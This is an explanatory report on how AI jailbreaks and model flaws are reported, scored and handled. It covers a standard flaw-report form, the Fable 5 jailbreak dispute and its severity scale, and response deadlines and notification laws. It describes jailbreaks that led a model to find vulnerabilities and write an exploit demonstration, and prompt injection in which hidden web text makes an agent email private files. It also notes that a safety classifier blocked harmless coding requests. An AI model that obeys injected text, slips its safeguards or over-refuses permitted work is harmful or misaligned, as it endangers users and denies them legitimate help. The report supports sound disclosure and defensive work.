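The event tested one fairly small open model, and the participants were hackers, who concentrated on breaking safeguards. Ordinary users would probably send a much wider mix of complaints. Payments averaged $37 per report, too little to attract the people who spend weeks on one finding for the five-figure rewards that labs now offer. Still, the judges worked nonstop all weekend, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), and 200 reports is a small number for a popular product.

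### What a checkable report contains

A good form could do some of the work the judges did in conversation. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues) proposed a standard flaw report that would be quick to fill in and easy for a developer to validate, triage and reproduce. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that the report covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and tags that help set its priority. For problems with a model's answers, the reporter should also state how often bad answers appear for relevant prompts.

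The table shows such a report, filled in for an invented, harmless case in which a cookbook app's assistant makes up recipes. It also includes some details that the DEF CON judges had to ask for.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Recipe assistant in a cookbook app, version 4.1 |
| Access and settings | Website, free account, memory off, English, user in Canada |
| Time | June 3, 2026, 2:00 to 4:30 p.m. UTC |
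| Session identifiers | Attached for all 400 conversations |
| Expected behavior | The help page promises recipes only from the book, and a clear statement when a dish isn't in it |
| Observed behavior | The assistant invents ingredients and steps for dishes that aren't in the book |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new chat and send one of the 20 attached requests, word for word |
| How the reporter chose the prompts | Made up 20 names of dishes before testing and dropped none |
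| Attempts and results | Ten chats per request, with invented recipes in 62 of 200 answers and for 17 of the 20 dishes |
| Comparison | For 20 dishes that are in the book, 198 of 200 answers gave the correct recipe |
| Grading rule | An answer counts as invented if it gives quantities or cooking steps; labels attached |
| Likely effect | Spoiled meals and wasted food; no known injury |
| Disclosure | Not public; also sent to the company that supplies the model |

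The assistant failed 31% of the time, and it failed on most of the invented dishes, so the problem isn't confined to one odd request. The comparison shows that it can find real recipes, which suggests that engineers should look at what it does when a search returns no results. A reviewer can check all of this without writing to the reporter.

Few people will supply this much. A user who reports one invented recipe has still helped the company, which can run the other 399 conversations itself. The essential details are those only the reporter has, such as the exact conversation, the time, the settings and whether anyone else knows about the problem.

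### FLARE-AI and the route to CERT/CC

Among the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared for FLARE-AI, the number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form used by MITRE, a US research organization. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones. To accommodate both, FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, depending on earlier answers.

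It starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the third is yes, FLARE-AI directs reporters to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. For example, the bank email would bring up questions about a malicious user, but the invented recipes would not.

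Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list. One option is VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs of software flaws. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. This gives a reporter some of what the proposed clearinghouse would provide.

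FLARE-AI opened in July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it. Before the launch, security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. These trials covered the experience of filing a report, and Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on triage for later research.

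That effect could be good or bad. A standard format lets a lab sort reports automatically and look up the original conversation. But the steps to reproduce a flaw and how often it occurs are optional, so a report can meet FLARE-AI's requirements and still give a reviewer little to check. Contact details are also optional. Leaving them out protects people who fear retaliation but prevents the kind of exchange that helped Farley.

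Easier distribution will also create more duplicate work. If one person sends a weak report to a dozen labs, a dozen teams have to assess it. Labs could reduce this by sharing their test results under the report's identification number, so that the second team to open it knows what the first one tried.

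## The Fable 5 dispute and the severity scale that followed

The DEF CON judges spent a weekend on a small open model, and a mistake would have had few consequences for them. In June 2026, a single report about Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model, led the US government to restrict the model in about a day. Anthropic agreed that the reported method had bypassed a safeguard but disagreed with the government about whether this made the model dangerous. The industry had no common severity scale for settling the question.

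### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. According to SC Media, Anthropic said at launch that more than 1,000 hours of deliberate attempts to bypass these safeguards had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection.

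Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, publicly made one of the two claims to have broken Fable 5, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. Anthropic said on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. Both sides could be right, since "jailbroken" can mean anything from one mildly improper answer to working malware.

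The other claim, from researchers at Amazon, led to the shutdown. On Thursday night, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share a report. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. On Friday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, according to Fortune (2026), and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

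By that evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

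In ninety minutes, a lab can run a prompt hundreds of times, but it probably can't train and test a new classifier or convince outsiders that an alarming-looking answer is harmless.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

### The comparison with weaker models

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides broadly agreed that the result reproduced, though Anthropic published no reproduction rate.

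Anthropic tested other models to find out whether the method added dangerous capability. Many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If these results are right, the report showed that a safeguard had failed, but not that attackers had gained anything. Keeping Fable 5 from foreign users would also have done little good, because they could get the same help from Kimi.

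This is a useful, fast severity check that other labs could copy. The day after the order, WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that models such as GPT-5.5 could find similar vulnerabilities.

But "could identify" doesn't specify how often a model finds the flaw or how much help it needs. Suppose half the suspected flaws Fable 5 reports are real, compared with one in 50 for a weaker model. Both models can find real flaws, but if an expert needs half an hour to check each suspected flaw, finding a real one takes an average of one hour with Fable 5 and 25 hours with the weaker model. A tester who already knows where the flaw is may also unintentionally steer the weaker model toward it. A fair comparison gives each model the same prompts and number of attempts, counts the false alarms, and hides the models' names from the grader. Anthropic's account doesn't include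 these details.

The comparison also tests only the outputs in the report, and an attacker who had the technique could try it on other flaws. Researchers may demonstrate a method on an easy flaw because that is quick or safe, and the same method might work on harder ones. Anthropic went further and said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic may well have tested that claim, but matching the reported outputs with weaker models can't establish it.

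Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work, which fits finding vulnerabilities better than developing an exploit. In the list of safeguards it published in July, Anthropic includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The government therefore had some reason to say that the safeguard had failed, even if this particular exploit was trivial.

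Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, agreed with Anthropic's reading, according to WireByte, and Resilient Cyber says she had reviewed parts of the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That result concerns the safeguards in general, so it is weak evidence of what Amazon's method could do.

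There is less evidence of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. However, Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

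### Who wanted which answer

Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding no added danger, because its newest product was off the market. It also chose the comparison models and ran the tests.

Amazon's interests are harder to judge. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown hurt it, but it also develops models of its own. Its willingness to act against its investment suggests that people there were really worried, but it doesn't show that they had checked whether a cheaper model could do the same thing.

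Once officials had shut down a major product over the threat, they had reason to call it serious. Axios places the order in a long-running conflict between the administration and Anthropic over what its models can do and how people may use them. By late June, both sides probably wanted a way out. A new classifier let the government say Anthropic had fixed the problem, while Anthropic said the problem had been minor. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards is more persuasive than its praise for the new ones, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls.

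An independent team with no stake in the result could have settled much of the dispute in a few days if it had the Amazon report and access to the models.

### What the fix cost users

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company gives no figure for variations on the technique.

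The new classifier blocked more coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 was already turning away many harmless requests because it had a much larger safety margin than earlier models. A blocked user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, which is much less disruptive than a flat refusal when the task is easy. It is more disruptive for security staff, who may have chosen Fable 5 because the older model couldn't do the job. Resilient Cyber reports that this happened during research for an article on jailbreaks, though we can't tell whether the new classifier or the original ones caused it.

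Anthropic therefore made its product worse to block behavior it considered harmless. With the model off the market, that was probably the right choice. Nineteen days without Fable 5 hurt users far more than some extra blocks, and the company could loosen the classifier later. But the benefit came mostly from satisfying the government. Normally, the same report would have justified little more than a note and perhaps a small adjustment at the next update.

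A lab that ships an emergency classifier should measure the share of harmless requests it blocks before and after the change, and set a date to review the classifier. Anthropic says it will keep refining this one but hasn't published either number, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth it.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic sketched a severity scale when it announced Fable 5's return and published a fuller draft soon after. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are also working on it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the aim as judging the impact of a jailbreak rather than simply whether one is possible. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has four axes.

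| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools already available? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work on? | One vulnerability, which scores 0 | Many different targets or tasks |
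| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost as easy to find |

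The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill at getting a language model to cooperate. A jailbreak might require a highly skilled prompter but produce output useful only to beginner hackers, or the reverse.

The grader scores capability gain first, up to a maximum of 4. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is "Informational," or CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the jailbreak's band: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below, so if "several" means five, a Critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a Low one.

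A lab can raise the resulting severity rating but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single dangerous output, the lack of a near-term fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed.

The floor is a sensible protection against a lab that wants its problems to look smaller, but it covers only the last step. A lab can still give low scores on the individual axes, and a zero on the first axis, capability gain, ends the process. By Anthropic's findings, the Amazon report would get that zero. Anthropic, whose model was shut down, therefore helped write a scale that would rate the report that caused the shutdown as merely informational. The rule is still reasonable, and Amazon is among the partners, but it makes capability gain the score that outsiders most need to be able to check.

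Adding the scores can also put reports in the wrong order. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4 and count equally. A famous trick that works on everything and saves a beginner a little time might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult technique that produces expert-level attacks of one type might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A triage team that followed the totals too closely would start with the first, when it should start with the second. A lab can use its discretion to raise the second score, but the floor prevents it from lowering the first.

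### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how capability gain changes with time. Log4Shell was a flaw in common logging software that let attackers take over servers. It became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems.

The same model behavior can get a different severity rating as other tools improve. If a jailbroken model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken current model finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains no new capability.

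This makes sense for setting priorities, because engineers shouldn't rush to block something a free scanner already does. It also means each score needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A jailbreak scored High a year ago should score lower now if other models have caught up. A score can also rise, for example when someone posts a confidential technique online.

A moving baseline can hide growing danger, because each new model may add only a little to what its rivals can already do while all of them together become far more dangerous than they were a few years ago. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses this as "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. Anthropic predicted at Fable 5's launch that other companies might release models of the same class with fewer protections within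 six to 12 months, according to SC Media. If one does, a jailbreak that gives full access to Fable 5's hacking skills could score close to zero, because attackers could use the other model instead. That score would be a fair guide to what Anthropic's engineers should do first, but it would badly understate the danger to the public, which governments will want to know about.

### Scoring a report on the day it arrives

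Early reports rarely contain enough information to score a jailbreak's severity. A typical report has a prompt, an answer and a claim. A specialist can guess at capability gain from the answer, but confirming it requires a comparison with other models. To score breadth, the lab has to try the technique on tasks the reporter didn't mention. To score ease of weaponization, it needs to know how often the prompt works, and to score discoverability, it has to ask how the reporter found the technique and who else has it.

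A lab could deal with this by scoring a range. Suppose a report shows a model finding one ordinary software flaw after an unusual prompt. On the first day, capability gain might be anywhere from 0, if weaker models can find the flaw, to 3, if the technique also works on much harder flaws. The lab should use the upper score to decide how soon to investigate, then run tests to narrow the range. A lab that entered only the 0 would stop scoring before considering breadth, which might be what made the report important.

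For the same reason, labs should judge capability gain by the worst output the technique can produce. A conscientious reporter may stop at a harmless demonstration, and a lab shouldn't penalize that restraint by closing the report as informational.

Anthropic calls the summed score provisional but doesn't say what happens when the first score is based on a mistake. Presumably the floor limits a lab's discretion but doesn't require it to keep a mistaken score. If a test shows that a supposedly new vulnerability is an old one, the lab should recalculate and record both scores and the reason for the change. Otherwise graders may give low scores at first to avoid getting stuck with a high one.

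Unreliability can lower a technique's score on two parts of the scale. If a technique produces many outputs and only a few work, an expert has to pick out the good ones, which lowers capability gain. If the prompt itself usually fails, the attacker needs more retries, which lowers ease of weaponization. A lab should measure these two kinds of unreliability separately, because a prompt might work once in 50 tries and then give a perfect answer, or work every time and give mostly useless output.

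The retries may deserve less weight than they get. The axis measures human effort, and a program can repeat a prompt with almost none unless the lab suspends suspicious accounts. But a program can't easily replace the expert who sorts good exploits from bad ones, so unreliable output is an obstacle for now.

### Where two graders would part ways

Graders can disagree about severity even with a mature scale, as with the software flaw that one source rated 8.1 and another rated 3.5. CJS has been public for only a few months, and no published test shows how often two people give the same jailbreak the same score.

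Graders are most likely to disagree about the baseline. In the Amazon case, one grader might compare the jailbreak with Fable 5 with its safeguards working and conclude that it added vulnerability finding and an exploit, while another might compare it with every tool on the market and conclude that it added nothing. Anthropic's draft clearly favors the second comparison but doesn't fully settle which tools count. A rival model that would help only after being jailbroken itself is a doubtful comparison, because if three labs had the same weakness, each could point to the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero.

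0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI, treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. This is better for deciding whom to warn, while CJS is better for judging what an attacker gains from one model. A lab that finds a jailbreak also works on other companies' models could record this separately and tell those companies.

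Government and company graders may not have the same information. Federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do, according to Axios. An official who uses classified results as a baseline could in good faith reach a different score from a lab that can't see them, and the official couldn't explain why.

Graders may also have different attackers in mind. MTS Live's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that the step up from weaker models to Mythos helps an amateur much more than it helps a hostile state, which may already employ hundreds of hackers. CJS reserves its top score for jailbreaks that produce "expert-level outputs" or speed up experts. But a model that turns amateurs into competent attackers could do enormous harm without teaching an expert anything. The words "expert-level outputs" may cover this case, but a grader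 who thinks mainly of experts could score the jailbreak too low.

MTS Live also distinguishes between getting one forbidden answer and running a long attack. Someone may get a single question past a classifier, but an autonomous takeover of a network takes dozens of steps, which gives the safeguards many chances to detect it. A grader who sees only the one answer has to guess whether the technique would keep working throughout a long attack. It would be better to test the technique on a long task in an isolated network.

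Because the bands are exponential, a small disagreement between graders can mean a large difference in expected harm. If each band is five times as serious as the last, graders who are two bands apart differ by a factor of 25. Labs could find out how common this is by giving 50 old reports, with names and earlier scores removed, to graders at several companies and publishing the results.

### Biology and hijacked agents

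The scale covers only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want labs to develop something similar for other catastrophic risks. They suggest building on existing standards, such as BioTIER for biology. The four questions make sense in any field, but the scoring would need to change.

In biology, one complete and correct recipe could be enough for a catastrophe. A jailbreak that produced one might still score low because it was narrow and hard to find, and a lab would have to use its discretion to raise the total. It seems unwise to rely on an exception for the most important case. Help for people without training should also count for more, because far more people might try to make a weapon if they didn't need years of laboratory experience. Comparing the output with that of weaker models is also harder. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works,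 but nobody should test a weapon recipe by following it, so specialists have to judge from the text.

Prompt injection fits the scale even less well. When hidden text on a web page gets an agent to email out private files, the attacker learns nothing about hacking that they couldn't learn from other tools. So a grader who applies the scale literally could score capability gain as zero and call the finding informational, even though the victim has lost the files. The severity depends on which data and systems the agent can reach and whether anyone has to approve its actions.

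Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same jailbreak technique is a small problem in a customer service chatbot and a large one in an agent that controls a company's servers. CJS has no axis for what the product can access. A lab could add this to its own triage record, but it often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model, so customers would have to do part of the scoring. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most companies never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

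### Criticism and adoption since July

Resilient Cyber's broader objection draws on two decades of experience with CVSS. The system gave security teams a common language, but many of them came to decide what to fix by score. The score didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected machine. The US cyber agency, CISA, has now replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers such factors. Labs or regulators could repeat the mistake if they attach automatic deadlines to CJS scores.

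Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem. Its capability gain axis depends on the availability of other tools, which CVSS leaves out of its basic score, and its discoverability axis gives some indication of the chance of an attack. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Labs can search their own logs for the technique, whereas a software company often can't see what happens on its customers' machines. Evidence of recent use should move a report up the queue whatever its severity band.

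The second objection is that companies shouldn't own the scale that grades their products. Resilient Cyber would prefer that CJS merge with work at an independent body, ideally the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. The OWASP system started with agents and covers AI weaknesses more broadly than CJS, so it could fill one of the gaps in CJS, but it was still at version 0.8. Anthropic is represented among the project's founding members, which should make a merger easier.

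Since labs have to be involved in grading, the more practical protection is to let outsiders check the grades. A lab could publish the score for each axis, the date and the comparison models without revealing the technique. A skeptic can test a grade like "capability gain 0, compared with eight public models on June 20" more easily than one like "minor."

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, a larger industry group, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes. In June, the forum's director told Congress that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026), so the proposal brings in two large developers that Anthropic hadn't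 named as partners.

The proposed scale is progress toward a common language, but a trade group proposing it doesn't mean its members' triage teams use it. Those teams could start by scoring the Amazon report. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the forum and know the evidence, and in June they appeared to disagree about how serious the report was. If their graders now independently reached the same score, it would be the first real evidence that the scale works.

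## How quickly labs should answer: interviews, standards and law

The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the Amazon report. People who report jailbreaks usually have the opposite complaint, that a lab takes weeks or never replies. How long is reasonable depends on which answer the reporter is waiting for, because a lab has several to give and can't give them all at once.

### Five clocks

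Every report starts five clocks. The replies here are invented ones to the stranger with the bank email.

| Clock | What stops it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The lab confirms that it has the report | "We have your message. Please quote number 4117." |
| First assessment | The lab says whether it could reproduce the behavior | "The prompt worked in 6 of 60 attempts." |
| Severity decision | The lab says how much the behavior matters | "We rate this as minor, because anyone can write such an email." |
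| Mitigation | The lab reduces the danger, or says that it won't | "We aren't planning a change." |
| Permission to publish | The lab says what the reporter may publish, and when | "You can publish this now." |

The steps in handling a report can finish in a different order. Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable 5 before the industry had any agreed way to rate the jailbreak. A promise to "respond within a week" doesn't mean much unless the lab says which step it means, since an automated email can acknowledge a report within seconds.

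ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for handling reports of software flaws, has long separated some of these steps. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), an edition since replaced, has one clause on acknowledging a report and another on staying in touch with the person who sent it. It also distinguishes remediation, such as a patch, from countermeasures, which reduce the impact of an attack and are mostly temporary. This distinction is useful for labs because they can often put a countermeasure in place long before they have a lasting fix. The next edition covers the process from preparation and receipt through verification to release and embargo periods (ISO, 2020).

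### What bug hunters mean by "timely"

The best evidence on what reporters want comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023). They asked 56 people who hunt software bugs for rewards to list the challenges they face, had 159 hunters rate how much each challenge mattered, and interviewed 24.

Poor responsiveness was the most common complaint, listed by 30 of the 56, and it also came first in the ratings. The researchers converted the ratings into a score for each challenge. The chance that a hunter considers challenge A worse than challenge B is:

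score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Poor responsiveness scored 0.130 and too many duplicates scored 0.078, so a bug hunter would rate poor responsiveness as the worse problem about 63% of the time. Disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity rating, scored 0.120, so a hunter would rate poor responsiveness as worse than those only 52% of the time. A lab that replied faster by judging reports carelessly would probably replace complaints about slow replies with complaints about its decisions.

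Bug hunters disagreed about what counts as a timely response. Five interviewees meant the time until they were paid, one meant the time until the first reply, one the time until the severity rating, and one the time until the patch. Five people described programs that had never replied to them or to others. Four said they could accept a late payment if the program kept them informed. Two would wait longer for a decision on a severe bug, while another expected programs to handle severe bugs faster.

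Akgul and colleagues conclude that programs should improve every kind of response time. They consider adding staff the most effective remedy and frequent status updates a cheaper one. A lab can also send updates when a delay is unavoidable.

One bug hunter accused programs of marking reports as needing more information, quietly fixing the bugs, lowering their severity, and then going silent. We have only the hunter's side, but labs should make this impossible, because a status that pauses the response deadline gives a busy team an easy way to look punctual.

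The study relies on what hunters remember and choose to say, and nobody timed the programs' replies. It also covers only people who were still hunting, which leaves out anyone who sent one report, heard nothing and gave up, so it may understate the harm of not replying. The interview counts can't show how common a view is, because each person discussed only some of the topics. Most people who report jailbreaks through a lab's general email address aren't expecting money, so they probably care more about the verdict and less about the payment date.

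### What maintainers see from the other side

Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, used the same approach with people who receive reports. They surveyed 51 open-source maintainers about the benefits and difficulties of reviewing reports, had 90 maintainers rate those benefits and difficulties, and interviewed 17. About three-quarters of the 51 had no security background.

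Low-quality reports and spam were the most common complaint, made by 22 of the 51, but ranked only fifth in the ratings. Maintainers were more bothered by hunters who cared about money or public credit instead of security, and by pressure to review reports quickly. Overstated severity ranked fourth. Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that exaggerated a flaw's impact, though six said reporters' severity ratings were right or close. One maintainer said people would "just check off all the maximums" to see whether they could get away with it.

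Hunters rated poor responsiveness as their biggest challenge, whereas maintainers rated a lack of communication with hunters as their smallest. This isn't surprising, because maintainers know what is happening to a report and hunters don't. A lab therefore can't find out whether it communicates well by asking its own triage team.

Two interviewees had felt threatened by reporters, and one wondered whether a reporter who didn't get an immediate answer might publish the flaw or exploit it. Three had seen someone publish a flaw before they had agreed to it. In one case, instructions for exploiting a flaw came out on the same day as the patch, just before the Christmas holidays.

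An experienced maintainer described a better habit as "acknowledge then think". Another recommended telling bug hunters at the start how long a decision might take. Both take little work, and three interviewees wanted templates to make replying even quicker. Two had also learned that ignoring duplicate reports tends to bring more of them.

The maintainers in the first survey and the interviews had all confirmed and fixed at least one valid report through the same bounty platform, huntr. These samples, too, leave out people who found the process hopeless and quit. Most of the maintainers were volunteers or had little funding, so a lab with paid staff has less excuse for being slow. Spam would probably rank higher now, because Ayala and colleagues finished their survey in May 2024, before the worst of the AI-written reports.

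### Deadlines in software security

In 2020, CISA ordered US federal agencies to publish rules for people who report flaws in government systems. The order, quoted in HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, requires each agency to set target times for acknowledging a report, assessing it and resolving the problem, and to track how long each step takes. Agencies must also tell people who report flaws when to expect an acknowledgement, according to TechTarget.

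CISA decided against making these targets binding. It explains in *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) that they are meant to help organizations measure their performance. Mandatory deadlines could put old bugs ahead of newer, more critical ones and lead to rushed fixes. Labs face both risks. A team that has to close a bank-email report by Friday may put off a weapon claim that arrived on Thursday, and a rushed classifier can block many harmless requests.

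CISA does set deadlines for a different job, repairing known flaws in the agencies' own systems. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes how staff choose a deadline based on whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether the system is exposed to the public, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how severe its technical impact would be. The agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to make the repair, or can wait for the system's next major upgrade. The most urgent cases also require a forensic investigation.

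This is a good model for labs because staff can answer four questions on the day a report arrives, long before they could complete a full severity score. The times don't transfer well because an agency usually has to install a patch someone else wrote, while a lab has to develop the mitigation.

Other deadlines limit how long a reporter has to stay silent. CERT/CC generally discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting it. If the company fixes it within the 90 days, Project Zero usually waits another 30 so that users can install the patch.

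The average repair in Atefi and colleagues' browser study took 74 to 81 days, which would have missed CERT/CC's deadline and met Project Zero's with a week or two to spare. There are far fewer measurements of how long reporters wait for a first reply. The curl project usually replies in under an hour, which shows that a small, committed team can respond that quickly but is little evidence of how fast a typical program replies.

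CERT/CC also handles some jailbreaks. Its public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' products, so a reporter who can't get an answer from a lab may be able to bring in CERT/CC as a coordinator.

### What AI labs promise

Anthropic's clearest promise is for software reports. In the rules of its main bug bounty, it promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and make its best efforts to keep the reporter updated. The rules set no reply time for jailbreak reports, which go to a separate email address, and no limit on how long a reporter may wait for written permission to publish a software flaw.

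When Anthropic opened a public form for universal jailbreaks in 2025, it said it would "be in touch within 7 days" if a submission succeeded, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A reporter who has heard nothing after seven days can't tell whether the technique failed the test or the lab is running late. Sending a short rejection to those whose submissions failed would solve this.

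In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed their severity. This is a strong commitment, but it applies only after confirmation, so Anthropic could take two weeks to confirm a jailbreak and still keep its promise. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so very few reports would qualify.

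The xAI case shows how little an acknowledgement can tell the person who reported a problem. By August 2026, ten months after Barton-Cooper reported chemical weapon instructions, xAI had still sent only the automated reply. The company may never have read the report, or it may have fixed the problem and told nobody. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't include a response from the company, so we can't tell which. Barton-Cooper couldn't tell either, and so had no way of knowing whether it was safe to publish.

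Two other researchers found a universal jailbreak in several leading models and had a similar experience when they told the developers, according to Futurism. Some developers never replied, and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty programs. That reply is disappointing, but researchers who get it at least know to try another route.

A lab can have reasons other than neglect for a long delay. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes a loophole that was still open in May 2026, weeks after the security company LayerX had reported it to Anthropic. Closing it might have stopped attackers from using Claude against a network, but it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend one. A lab that leaves a loophole open for such a reason should tell the reporter so, which stops the mitigation clock just as a fix does.

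All of these accounts come from people with a complaint, and satisfied reporters have less reason to talk to journalists. Labs could provide better evidence by publishing how long reporters wait at each step, including the slowest tenth of cases. Bounty platforms already show responsiveness figures to help hunters choose between programs.

People who lose faith in a lab's private reporting channel may publish their findings instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some dissatisfied researchers will publish to gain attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix, and point to a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. One bug hunter told Akgul and colleagues in an interview that frustration makes exploiting a bug more attractive.

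### Legal duties to notify governments

Several laws require AI companies to tell a government about dangerous events, sometimes within a day.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Whom the company must tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules in effect since September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident in a product | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
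| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models, in effect since August 2025 | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are at immediate risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |

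The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models makes "undue delay" more specific. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

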